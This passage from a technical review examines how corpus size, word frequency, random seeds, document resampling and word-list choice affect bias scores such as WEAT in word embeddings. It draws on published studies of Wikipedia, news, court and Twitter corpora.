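| PubMed, 2 words | 2.2 million | −0.42 | −1.40 | −0.98 | 0.18 | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| PubMed, 30 words | 2.2 million | 0.67 | −1.20 | −0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72* | 0.04 |
| GAP | 7,400 | 1.44* | 1.04 | 0.71 | −0.64 | 0.77* | 0.66 |

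GAP has by far the smallest vocabulary, but its average is as high as Twitter's and its career and family score is the highest in the table. Its descriptions of men and women evidently still differ, even though its pronouns are balanced. PubMed is a huge corpus and has the lowest average in both versions.

The GAP results are weak evidence, though. Six of the eight maths words are missing from the GAP vocabulary, so the score of 1.04 depends on only two maths words. The published p-value for the strength and weakness test is 0.0018, but a score of 0.77 should give about 0.08 with the eight strength words and six weakness words that remain.

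The GAP vectors also seem poor. When Chaloner and Maldonado clustered them, one cluster was mostly words ending in *-ed*, including *hatred* and the name *Jared*. With so little text, the fastText vectors may reflect spelling more than meaning. The career and family score of 1.44 uses seven words per list and is clearly significant, but the permutation test does not account for errors in the gender vectors.

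PubMed is a stronger counterexample to the size rule. Its vocabulary contains nearly all the test words, and a corpus that large should have many examples of the common ones. Chaloner and Maldonado expected little bias in scientific writing, but PubMed's maths and arts score of −1.40 is a strong reversed association. Part of the cause may be that some test words have different meanings in medical papers, where *novel* nearly always means new. Without a non-social test or a similarity benchmark, it is hard to say how well the vectors capture the intended meanings.

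The two PubMed versions also show how much training settings matter, as Mirzaev and colleagues found with vector dimension. Both versions were trained on the same text, but learning from 30 neighbouring words instead of 2 raised all five scores, including the career and family score, which rose by 1.09.

Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that unusual spellings and hashtags on Twitter divide the evidence about a word among many forms, which would weaken its associations. Charlesworth and colleagues benefited from doing the opposite, merging word forms. If Chaloner and Maldonado are right, the variety of forms could help explain why Lauscher and Glavaš found less bias in tweets than in Wikipedia.

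### How large a size effect could remain hidden?

These results show that larger corpora do not always produce stronger stereotypes. Size could still have a moderate effect that is hidden by differences in text type. A smaller PubMed corpus might have scored even lower, and a larger set of telephone calls might have scored higher.

Charlesworth and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. A straight line fitted to the seven averages rises by only 0.02 for each tenfold increase in corpus size, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. In the Arabic news corpora, the maths and arts score rose by 0.75 when the text grew a little more than threefold, or about 1.4 per tenfold increase. An effect that steep is unlikely in the English corpora, at least for common words, but a rise of 0.5 per tenfold increase is compatible with the data. The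 fit also depends heavily on the adult books, the only corpus with more than 7 million words.

Those books could provide a better test, because the type of text would stay the same as the corpus size changed. Charlesworth and colleagues chose them at random from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and have published their data and code. One could draw random samples of 2, 5 and 10 million words from the 40 million, train vectors on each and run the same four tests, along with a similarity benchmark. Repeating the tests with rarer words, such as *algebra* and *symphony*, would show whether those associations need more text than the ones between women and home.

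## Word frequency as a second distortion: altered copies of Wikipedia

A text sample ten times as large contains about ten times as many occurrences of each word. The extra examples reduce random noise in the vectors, but they could also change bias scores, because a word's vector reflects how common the word is as well as what it means. Two corpora could therefore give different bias scores even if their writers described men and women in exactly the same way. Two studies by a group in Buenos Aires used altered copies of the English Wikipedia to find out how much frequency alone affects similarity and bias.

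### Shuffling every word

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) grouped the words of Wikipedia by how often they occur and computed the average cosine of 500 random word pairs for each combination of groups. Pairs of frequent words had the highest average in skip-gram, GloVe and fastText. This could be because common English words really are closer in meaning.

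To test whether the vectors depend on word frequency, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random and trained the vectors again. Shuffling preserves each word's count but makes its neighbours random. If the vectors ignored frequency, every combination of frequency groups would have about the same average cosine. Instead, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still had high cosines with one another, and the averages for other combinations were mostly lower. Four further shuffles showed the same pattern. The dependence on frequency also appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, and none of the settings significantly weakened it.

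Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, shuffled a 500-million-token slice of Wikipedia and gives a reason for the GloVe result. When neighbours are random, the expected number of times that two words occur together depends only on their own counts, n:

$$\log X_{ij} \approx \log n_i + \log n_j + \text{constant}$$

GloVe fits its vectors to these logarithms, so it can learn only frequency. In principle, the b terms in its equation could account for both counts, leaving nothing for the vectors to represent. One likely reason they don't is that GloVe skips pairs that never occur together. A pair of rare words enters the calculation only if the two words occur together by chance, and its count is then higher than their frequencies would predict.

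Shuffling removes much of the structure in normal embeddings. Word vectors usually fill fewer dimensions than random points with the same overall spread. When Quigley measured this shortfall among each word's nearest neighbours, skip-gram kept only 13 percent of it after shuffling and GloVe kept none. Over longer distances, at least 87 percent remained. So how close neighbours are arranged depends on context, but much of the large-scale shape comes from frequency and training settings. A bias score compares words such as *algebra* and *she*, which are not usually close neighbours, so it may be more affected by frequency than a list of nearest neighbours.

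Neither Wikipedia study varied the size of the corpus. The closest evidence comes from the skip-gram vectors after each pass through the shuffled text. After the first pass, the vectors of rare words had probably moved little from their random starting points. The frequency pattern became clearer with each further pass. A larger corpus also gives each vector more updates, so it might strengthen the pattern in the same way, but nobody has tested this directly.

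### Why frequent words lean male

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored each of about 222,000 Wikipedia words by its mean cosine with eight female terms minus its mean cosine with eight male terms. Frequent words leaned male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

Frequent words also leaned male in five shuffled copies of Wikipedia, where no word has any real association with either gender. Above about 10,000 occurrences, the average male lean was large compared with the variation among words. Valentini and colleagues attribute this lean to the unequal counts of the male and female terms. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and *she* 3.5 million. *Hers*, the rarest of the sixteen terms, occurs 5,706 times, compared with 9.6 million for *his*. Because frequent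 words have similar vectors, a frequent word tends to lie closer to *he* than to *she*, whatever it means.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT implicitly requires the two sets of attribute words to be equally frequent. Their argument concerns vector length, which depends on word frequency. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both *he* and *she*. If the vector for *he* has length 5 and the vector for *she* has length 4, the cosines are 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20 and 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so the word appears to lean female only because *he* has the longer vector.

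Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that the problem often goes unnoticed because pairs such as *man* and *woman* have roughly equal counts in most corpora. In Wikipedia that is true of *boy* and *girl*, but *man* is almost twice as common as *woman*. The proof also assumes that the vectors reproduce the corpus statistics perfectly, which real vectors don't. It shows that unequal counts can distort the score, but it doesn't predict the pattern in the shuffled text, where frequent words moved towards the more frequent gender terms. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite distortion in BERT, an early language model, where cosines understate the similarity of frequent words.

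Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* that frequent words leaned male in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. Of the 100 most frequent words, 93 leaned male, as did 77 percent of the top 1,000 and 55 percent of the top 100,000. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that English treats men as the default, but shuffled text produces a similar gradient, so frequency could explain at least part of it. They could not run the shuffled test because they used ready-made vectors and didn't have the training text. Frequency is a poor explanation for their other results, in which words that leaned female clustered around subjects such as cooking and fashion, and words that leaned male around subjects such as sport and engineering.

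### Deleting sentences with *he*

In their second experiment, Valentini and colleagues left the text in order but changed how often one word occurs. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until its count fell from nearly 12 million to 1 million, then to 100,000, then to 10,000. The count of *she* fell only from 3.5 to 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences use *he* in the same way, on average, as before.

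They then scored 4,384 words by their cosine with *she* minus their cosine with *he*. If the score measured only association, it should have stayed about the same. Instead, it shifted in a different way for each algorithm as *he* became rarer:

| Algorithm | Frequent words | Rare words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip-gram | Move towards *she* | Little change |
| GloVe | Move towards *she* | Move towards *he* |
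| fastText | Move towards *she* | Move towards *she* |

With fastText, every frequency group leaned female on average once *he* was rare enough. The effect was strongest in GloVe, because frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. Some words' bias scores changed sign. With *he* at its rarest, *war*, *battle* and *art* looked more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* looked more male than *wrestler*.

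Random noise is an unlikely explanation. An error in the vector for *he* would affect thousands of words at once, but there is no obvious reason it would sort them by frequency. Valentini and colleagues also compared *african* with *european* for ethnicity and *rich* with *poor* for wealth. They varied the count of *european* and *poor* between 10,000 and 1 million, duplicating sentences where they needed more occurrences than Wikipedia contains. The scores shifted in much the same way as for gender. When they made *she* rarer instead of *he*, skip-gram and GloVe behaved as before, but fastText did not. The researchers have no explanation for this difference.

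A thousandfold cut is far more than the usual difference between two real corpora. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) made a smaller change. They doubled the sampling of sentences containing *boy* and retrained GloVe. The difference between the vectors for *boy* and *girl* changed in direction, and its length changed by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for *man* and *woman*. Smaller changes in frequency therefore have measurable effects, but they probably don't often turn a male word into a female one.

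### When the distortion reaches a WEAT score

Both Wikipedia studies score one word at a time. A WEAT instead compares two lists of target words, so a shift that affects both lists equally cancels out. In the toy example from the first section, adding 0.10 to all four associations changes neither the gap between the lists nor the spread, so the effect size stays at 1.90.

But suppose that the arts words are more common, and that frequency adds 0.10 only to them. Their associations rise from −0.04 and 0.00 to 0.06 and 0.10, the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02, and the effect size falls to 0.89. If the maths words were more common, frequency would widen the gap instead. Frequency is therefore most likely to distort a WEAT when the two attribute lists differ in frequency and the two target lists do too.

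Both conditions held in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), which compared tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. The researchers first trained shared CBOW vectors on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each, so corpus size was the same everywhere. A WEAT measured how much closer African American names were to unpleasant words than European American names were. The scores correlated with residents' average implicit bias against Black people (0.23) and with four other measures of racial attitudes or segregation.

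All five relationships lost significance once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among the names in the tweets. For implicit bias, the coefficient fell to 0.06. Their explanation is that people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, and that embeddings place rare words together. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local tweets and end up closer to the unpleasant words. Three of the original correlations had also been in the wrong direction. For example, WEAT scores were lower in areas with more racial resentment.

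Van Loon and colleagues call the measured bias a complete artefact, which goes a little too far. The coefficient for residential segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, and a non-significant result does not rule out a remaining link. Still, the frequency of names could explain most of what had looked like regional prejudice.

### A measure based on counts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind the PPMI scores in earlier sections, needs no vectors. For a word x and a list of words A,

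$$\text{PMI}(x, A) = \log \frac{P(x, A)}{P(x)\,P(A)}$$

where P(x, A) is the probability of finding x within a set distance, such as ten words, of any word in A. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure gender bias as the PMI of a word with female terms (A) minus its PMI with male terms (B). The overall frequency of x cancels out, which leaves

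$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 words near female terms, 80 of which are *nurse*, and 300,000 words near male terms, 60 of which are *nurse*. The probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0002, so *nurse* is four times as likely near female terms and its bias score is log 4, or 1.39. Deleting a random half of the text around male terms would leave about 30 occurrences in 150,000 words, so the probability would still be 0.0002. Doubling the whole corpus would not change the score either. In the real Wikipedia, the score for *nurse* was 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely near female terms.

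The PMI scores match real-world figures about as well as scores from vectors do. The correlation between PMI scores and the share of women in different occupations was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For the share of women among people with unisex names, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75.

Valentini and colleagues found no clear relation between PMI bias and word frequency in either normal or shuffled Wikipedia. PMI leaned slightly male at all frequencies, even in the shuffled text, where the correct answer is zero. When comparing two corpora, a small constant lean would matter less than one that varies with frequency.

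### Why PMI struggles in small corpora

PMI has the advantage that its uncertainty can be calculated from the counts. If f is the number of times the word occurs near each list, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{f_{x,A}} + \frac{1}{f_{x,B}}}$$

With 80 and 60 occurrences, the standard error is 0.17, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.9 to 5.6. In a corpus one twentieth the size, the expected counts are 4 and 3. The ratio is still four, but the interval now runs from 0.9 to 18, so the bias is no longer significant. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats occurrences as independent, and a single article about a nurse may contain the word many times.

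About one time in 20, the word would also, by chance, never occur near male terms instead of the expected 3 times. The logarithm is then undefined, so researchers replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.01 would raise the score from 1.39 to about 7.1. Valentini and colleagues found that PMI scores varied more among rarer words even in the whole of Wikipedia, and even after excluding words with fewer than 100 occurrences. In the smaller Arabic news corpora, many words might never occur near a gender term.

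PMI also captures only direct associations. If one text has women near *nurse* and another has them near *nursing*, an embedding can combine the two associations, but PMI treats them as unrelated. Longer word lists partly make up for this. The ability to combine associations can also make embeddings exaggerate them. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia with their association in skip-gram vectors, using a measure that should give the same value for both if the vectors reproduced the corpus statistics exactly. For 68 stereotyped words, such as *nurse* and *architect*, the average strength was 0.25 in the text and 0.45 in the vectors. For 200 neutral words, it was about 0.12 in both.

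PMI and an embedding test can therefore disagree even when each accurately measures what it is meant to measure. PMI is better for testing whether a large corpus contains a direct association. It is less informative about what an embedding has learned, and in a small corpus it may provide very little information.

### Equal associations, different scores

Frequency could distort a comparison between corpora if male and female terms make up different shares of the text. A corpus of sports news probably has a higher ratio of *he* to *she* than a corpus of novels, which could change the bias score even if both describe women in the same way. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute words with similar average counts, or duplicating documents until the counts match. Balancing every word in a list of eight is difficult, though, and other researchers have instead tried to train embeddings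 that don't depend on frequency.

Second, a larger corpus raises all the counts even if the shares stay the same. This might have contributed to the rise in the Arabic maths and arts scores between 300,000 and 1 million sentences. Some of the maths words are also everyday news words, so they are probably more common than *symphony*. If male terms are more common than female ones in the news as well, frequency would pull the maths list towards the male terms, and more text might strengthen that pull. However, the combined corpus's score was no higher, which is evidence against this explanation.

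Shuffling the Arabic corpora would test this directly. Researchers could train vectors on several shuffled copies of each size and run the same WEAT. Any consistent difference in results between sizes would have to come from frequency and training, because the shuffled text contains no stereotypes.

A similarity benchmark can't replace this test. Deleting sentences with *he* should hardly affect the vectors for *money* and *cash*, so the score on a benchmark of such pairs would barely change, even though the gender scores of thousands of words would shift. If a larger corpus gives a higher bias score but the same benchmark score, noisy vectors become a less likely explanation for the increase, which could still come from word frequency rather than additional stereotypes.

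## How much bias scores vary between training runs

Training the same algorithm twice on the same text usually gives two slightly different embeddings, and therefore two different bias scores. Word2vec and GloVe start from random vectors, which are set by a number called the random seed. The corpus is also partly random, because it is a sample of what its writers wrote or might have written. A difference in bias between a small and a large corpus means little unless it is larger than the difference a new seed or a new sample of similar text would produce.

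### Resampling the documents

*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) measured both kinds of variation in six English corpora: sports and music articles from the *New York Times*, posts from two Reddit forums about science and history, and opinions from two US federal appeals courts. Based on the number and average length of their documents, the corpora contain about 2.6 to 20.5 million words each, similar to the Arabic news corpora. The paper used skip-gram, GloVe, LSA and a PPMI table compressed by SVD.

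For each algorithm and corpus, researchers in one study trained 50 embeddings on exactly the same text, so that only randomness in the algorithm could change the vectors. They trained another 50 with the documents in a different random order each time, and 50 more on bootstrap samples. To bootstrap a corpus of N documents, one draws N documents at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some documents then appear several times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The variation between embeddings trained on different bootstrap samples estimates how much results would vary between different corpora from the same source.

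Antoniak and Mimno picked 20 common topic words for each corpus and measured how much their cosine similarities with other words varied across the 50 embeddings. Changing the order of the documents made almost no difference. Bootstrapping increased the variation for all four algorithms, though only slightly for PPMI, which already varied most. Retraining on the same text with new seeds therefore understates the uncertainty.

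The differences can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Across seven skip-gram embeddings trained on bootstrap samples of one court's opinions, no word was always among the ten closest to *pregnancy*. One list included *viability* and *abortion*, and another included *incarceration* and *visit*. A researcher with only one of these embeddings could draw different conclusions about how the judges wrote about pregnancy, depending on which one it was.

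When Antoniak and Mimno repeated the experiment with a fifth of each corpus, the cosines varied more. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a fifth of the text should produce about 2.2 times as much variation.

Resampling whole documents instead of single sentences also made the cosines vary more. A defendant's name may occur a hundred times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so leaving out that opinion removes the name entirely. Resampling sentences would nearly always keep some of those occurrences, and can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

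They recommend averaging over several bootstrap samples, especially for small corpora, and said in a talk that about 20 are enough. According to *Reading Notes* (2018), a summary of their paper, the variance stabilized after 25 samples.

### Changing only the random seed

Antoniak and Mimno studied single cosines. A WEAT averages many of them, which cancels some of the variation, but its scores still change from run to run. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues trained GloVe with ten different seeds on each of two corpora. The table gives the average effect sizes and the standard deviations between seeds:

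| Corpus | Tokens | Science, arts | Instruments, weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 17 million | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |
| *New York Times*, 1987–2007 | 976 million | 1.14 ± 0.12 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |

The *New York Times* corpus is 57 times as large as the Wikipedia corpus, but its science and arts bias score is only 0.18 higher. With ten runs on each corpus, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is about 0.05 to 0.31, counting only the variation between seeds. A researcher who trained once on each corpus would find more bias in the smaller one about 17 percent of the time. The corpora also differ in text type, and the vectors had 75 dimensions for Wikipedia and 200 for the *Times*, so the difference may not be due to corpus size at all.

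The non-social instruments score rose much more, from 0.11 to 1.32. Equal noise in all the vectors can't explain this, because enough noise to lower the instruments score that much would also have lowered the science score to about 0.1. A more likely reason is that words such as *harpsichord* and *slingshot* are rare in an encyclopedia written in simple English. A failed non-social test therefore doesn't prove that the vectors in a social test are poor.

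Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied the scores of individual words. They trained skip-gram and GloVe with 32 seeds each on three corpora, for 192 embeddings in total. Two corpora came from the same Reddit forums, one on science (158 million tokens) and one on history (137 million). The third was WikiText-103, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. Du, Fang and Nguyen give its size as 527 million tokens, but Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, count 99 million words in it.

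They scored each word with 23 gender pairs, such as *father* and *mother*, using three different measures:

- **Cosine difference:** the word's cosine with the male term minus its cosine with the female term.
- **RIPA:** how far the word's vector extends along the line between the two gender terms.
- **Neighbour score:** how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male, minus how many lean female, divided by 100.

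Reliability here is roughly the share of variation in a word's scores that comes from real differences between gender pairs rather than from the random seed. It was above 0.6 for most words with all three measures, and results were similar across the three corpora. Values below 0.5 count as poor. With skip-gram on WikiText-103, about 0.01 percent of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary, which includes many rarer words.

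The three measures agreed less well with one another. Agreement was low for most words, although the correlation between any two measures was at least 0.84. Du and colleagues then estimated what explains the differences in reliability and agreement between words:

| Factor | Reliability across seeds | Agreement between measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties of the word (and, for reliability, the measure) | 32.6% | 5.8% |
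| Algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unexplained | 48.2% | 48.4% |

The choice of corpus hardly mattered, but all three corpora have around 100 million tokens or more, so the result is weak evidence about a corpus of 7 million.

Whether the words in a list showed similar bias depended on the corpus. The maths words showed consistent gender bias in the science forum text, but in the history forum text their consistency was low and depended heavily on the algorithm and the measure. Comparing bias scores for maths words between different types of text is therefore risky, even if each score barely changes between random seeds.

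### Removing a few documents

Brunet and colleagues also looked for the documents that affect a WEAT score most. They define a document's contribution as the score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it. Retraining without each of 1.4 million newspaper articles in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the effect on each word's vector. Like Vallebueno and colleagues, they held the context vectors fixed. The estimate can be written as

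$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - \left( \sum_j f(X_{ij})\, v_j v_j^{\top} \right)^{-1} \sum_j \left[ f(\tilde{X}_{ij})\, \tilde{r}_{ij} - f(X_{ij})\, r_{ij} \right] v_j$$

A tilde marks values computed without the document, and r is the error in GloVe's equation for a pair of words. The inverted sum also appears in Vallebueno and colleagues' formula for uncertainty, so removing a document tends to move the vectors of rare words the most.

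To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the score matched almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing a few carefully chosen articles had a large effect on the science and arts score:

| Articles removed | Share of all articles | Removing those that raise the score most | Removing those that lower it most |
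| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.03% | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | 0.10% | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | 0.34% | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | 1.02% | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100 percent reverses the stereotype. Removing 300 articles took the score from 0.96 to about −0.8.

The most influential *New York Times* article changed the score by about half a percent, while the ten most influential Wikipedia articles changed it by an average of about 4 percent each. Individual documents therefore matter much more in the Wikipedia corpus, which is smaller. But the *New York Times* corpus was no harder to manipulate in proportion to its size. Removing 1,000 of its articles, or 0.07 percent, reversed its science and arts score, probably because there were so many articles to choose from.

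Removing a random set of articles changed a score significantly in only two of 36 cases, about as many as one would expect by chance. Both sets were from Wikipedia and affected only the instruments test. This doesn't contradict Antoniak and Mimno's results, because the largest random sets contained only 3.4 percent of the Wikipedia articles and 0.7 percent of the newspaper articles, while a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the documents.

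Many of the most influential newspaper articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*. For example, an obituary of a male astronomer raised the score, while an article about obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. *Astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their word lists, and the vectors of rarer words moved more. In a small corpus, the score could depend on whether the corpus happened to include a few influential articles.

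Removing the 10,000 articles that most raised the GloVe bias score, less than 1 percent of the corpus, also cut the bias score for word2vec (CBOW) from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on analogies did not change significantly, so a general test of vector quality would not have revealed the difference.

### Changing the word lists

The choice of words adds uncertainty even when the vectors are exact. The permutation test misses part of this uncertainty because it treats the attribute words as fixed. In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue that this approach gives false confidence. They simulated tests with 16 target words and eight attribute words on each side, drawing every cosine distance from the same normal distribution so that there was no bias. They report that about 38 percent of 10,000 simulations still gave an effect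 size at least as extreme as 1.27, which looks large.

That percentage appears to be a mistake. With these settings, a score above 1.27 or below -1.27 should occur less than 1 percent of the time, and the paper's permutation test gives a p-value of 0.0086 for the same score. The graph of simulated scores also extends well beyond 2, the maximum for a WEAT with word lists of equal length, so the scores were probably scaled incorrectly.

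Their broader objection, which doesn't depend on the 38 percent figure, is that a WEAT averages over the attribute words before testing for significance and so hides differences among them. If maths words were close to *he* but not to *brother* or *son*, the p-value could be the same as if they were moderately close to all three. A different set of male terms might then give a different result.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian model that uses every individual cosine distance. It estimates how far each target word lies from words in its own stereotype, words from other stereotypes, neutral words and ordinary words about people. The model shares information between target words, which helps when lists are short. In vectors from Google News, GloVe and Reddit, the intervals were fairly wide and the average differences between word groups were not very large. But the model analyses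 one embedding at a time, so it doesn't show how much the results would change after retraining.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno tested word lists from earlier research. They collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers and trained skip-gram on 20 bootstrap samples of each of four corpora, which had between 7 and 99 million words each. In one example, they compared six lists of female terms with a set of unpleasant words to see whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography, so whether the genres appeared to differ depended on the list.

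Some pairs of word lists are too similar to measure a contrast between them. For example, a list of Black American surnames and a list of white American surnames both contain *Harris* and *Robinson*. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an embedding separates two lists, this pair scored 0.05, compared with 0.93 for career and family words.

Researchers normally use the same word lists when comparing corpora of two sizes, so some of the uncertainty cancels out. Some remains because extra text may affect scores from lists of rare words and lists of common words differently. Antoniak and Mimno recommend checking results with alternative lists, particularly when comparing corpora.

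### Runs and intervals for a size comparison

A size comparison should include at least 20 to 25 bootstrap samples of each corpus, with a new seed for each. Twenty-five runs estimate the standard deviation of the bias score to within about 14 percent, and five runs only to within about 35 percent. If the two corpora share no documents, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

$$(d_{\text{large}} - d_{\text{small}}) \pm 2\sqrt{SD_{\text{large}}^2 + SD_{\text{small}}^2}$$

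where each SD is the standard deviation across the bootstrap samples. If it were 0.25 for the small corpus and 0.15 for the large one, the margin would be 0.58. A difference of 0.5 could then easily be due to chance.

Dividing these standard deviations by the square root of the number of runs would be wrong, because more runs average out the effect of the seed but add no new text. The uncertainty about which documents ended up in the corpus remains. Taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores would avoid the formula but require hundreds of runs, because 25 scores are too few to estimate the extremes well.

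The two d values should come from the original corpora, averaged over several seeds. Antoniak and Mimno's advice to average over bootstrap samples works well for describing a single corpus, but it could distort a comparison between corpora of different sizes. Bootstrap samples repeat some documents and omit others, so they contain less distinct text than the original. If less text lowers bias scores, the bootstrap averages will be too low, probably by more for the smaller corpus.

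The non-social tests and any alternative word lists need the same intervals, which take little extra work because researchers can run every test on the same embeddings. For GloVe, researchers can use Vallebueno and colleagues' formula to estimate part of the uncertainty with less computation.

Where there is enough text, training on several separate corpora of each size is better than bootstrapping because each corpus contains new documents. The Arabic news study reports only one run per corpus, but its seven yearly pairs can serve as repeats. Their average difference is 0.75, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 1.10.

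## Using similarity benchmarks as a control

When a larger corpus gives a higher bias score, the extra text may have added stereotype or only improved the vectors. Repeating the runs can't distinguish these explanations without a measure of vector quality. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, measured quality and bias together on 520,798 articles from 47 American news websites.

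They grouped the articles by each site's political leaning, using ratings from the news aggregator AllSides. This gave them 285,398 liberal articles, 89,675 neutral ones and 145,725 conservative ones. For each group they made vectors in four ways:

- **Word2vec:** skip-gram vectors of 300 numbers, trained only on the articles.
- **Frequency-agnostic:** a neural network learns to predict text while a second network tries to tell from the vectors which words are rare. Training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds, so the vectors end up carrying less information about frequency. This method also uses only the articles.
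- **Fine-tuned BERT:** BERT, which has already learned from a large amount of other text, gets further training on the articles. It then computes a vector for each word on its own, without a sentence.
- **Averaged BERT:** BERT, without further training, computes a vector for a word in every sentence of the articles that contains it. The word's final vector is the average.

They scored all the vectors on WordSim353 and MEN and ran three WEATs. The gender test uses male and female terms with career and family words. The other two use pleasant and unpleasant words, one with European American and African American names and one with terms for Christianity and Islam. A positive score means a bias against women, African Americans or Islam. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three groups of articles, with the original BERT for comparison:

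| Vectors | WordSim353 | MEN | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2vec | −0.02 to 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.04 | −0.17 to 0.23 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.30 to 0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.80 to 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.66 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Averaged BERT | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
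| Original BERT | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.62 |

The similarities between the word2vec vectors are almost unrelated to human judgements, and their nine bias scores average 0.00. The frequency-agnostic vectors come from the same articles, and all nine of their scores are above 0.5. The low word2vec scores are therefore no evidence that the articles are free of stereotypes.

Bias scores from bad vectors can also look like a real finding. Spliethöver and colleagues expected more bias in conservative articles than in liberal ones. On the gender test, the word2vec scores differed by 0.38 in that direction, almost as much as the largest difference from any method (0.40). On the religion test, they differed by 0.60 in the opposite direction. The vectors scored near zero on the similarity benchmarks, so both differences are probably noise.

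Among the vectors that do better on the benchmarks, higher scores do not go with more bias. Averaged BERT has the best benchmark scores, but its nine bias scores average 0.43, compared with 0.78 for the frequency-agnostic vectors and 0.58 for fine-tuned BERT. These averages come from different algorithms, and BERT also has associations from its earlier training, so they don't show how bias would change if one algorithm's vectors improved. A poor benchmark score makes a bias score unreliable, but not always low. The original BERT, for example, is near the bottom on both benchmarks but has an ethnicity score of 1.23.

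The three groups of articles also differ in size, but the bias scores do not correspond to group size. There are more than three times as many liberal articles as neutral ones. The frequency-agnostic scores average 0.78 for the liberal articles, 0.70 for the neutral ones and 0.87 for the conservative ones. With averaged BERT, all three group averages are between 0.41 and 0.44.

### Did word2vec have too little text?

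Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that word2vec may have scored near zero because the corpus was too small. Other skip-gram results make that unlikely. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained skip-gram on articles from two news sites, HuffPost and Breitbart, that they had also collected from Common Crawl. *Contextual Skipgram* (2021) reports scores for text8, an extract from Wikipedia that contains about 17 million tokens according to *What the Vec?* (2018). The table adds the two smallest samples from Sahlgren and Lenci:

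| Training text for skip-gram | Tokens (millions) | WordSim353 | MEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuffPost | 68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Breitbart | 39 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| text8 | 17 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| British web pages | 10 | – | 0.27 |
| British web pages | 1 | – | 0.12 |

Spliethöver and colleagues do not give token counts. If their articles are about as long as those from HuffPost and Breitbart, the neutral group has 40 to 60 million tokens and the liberal group has 140 to 190 million. Word2vec should have produced correlations of 0.5 or more with that much text, but its best MEN score was 0.04, a third of what Sahlgren and Lenci got from a million words.

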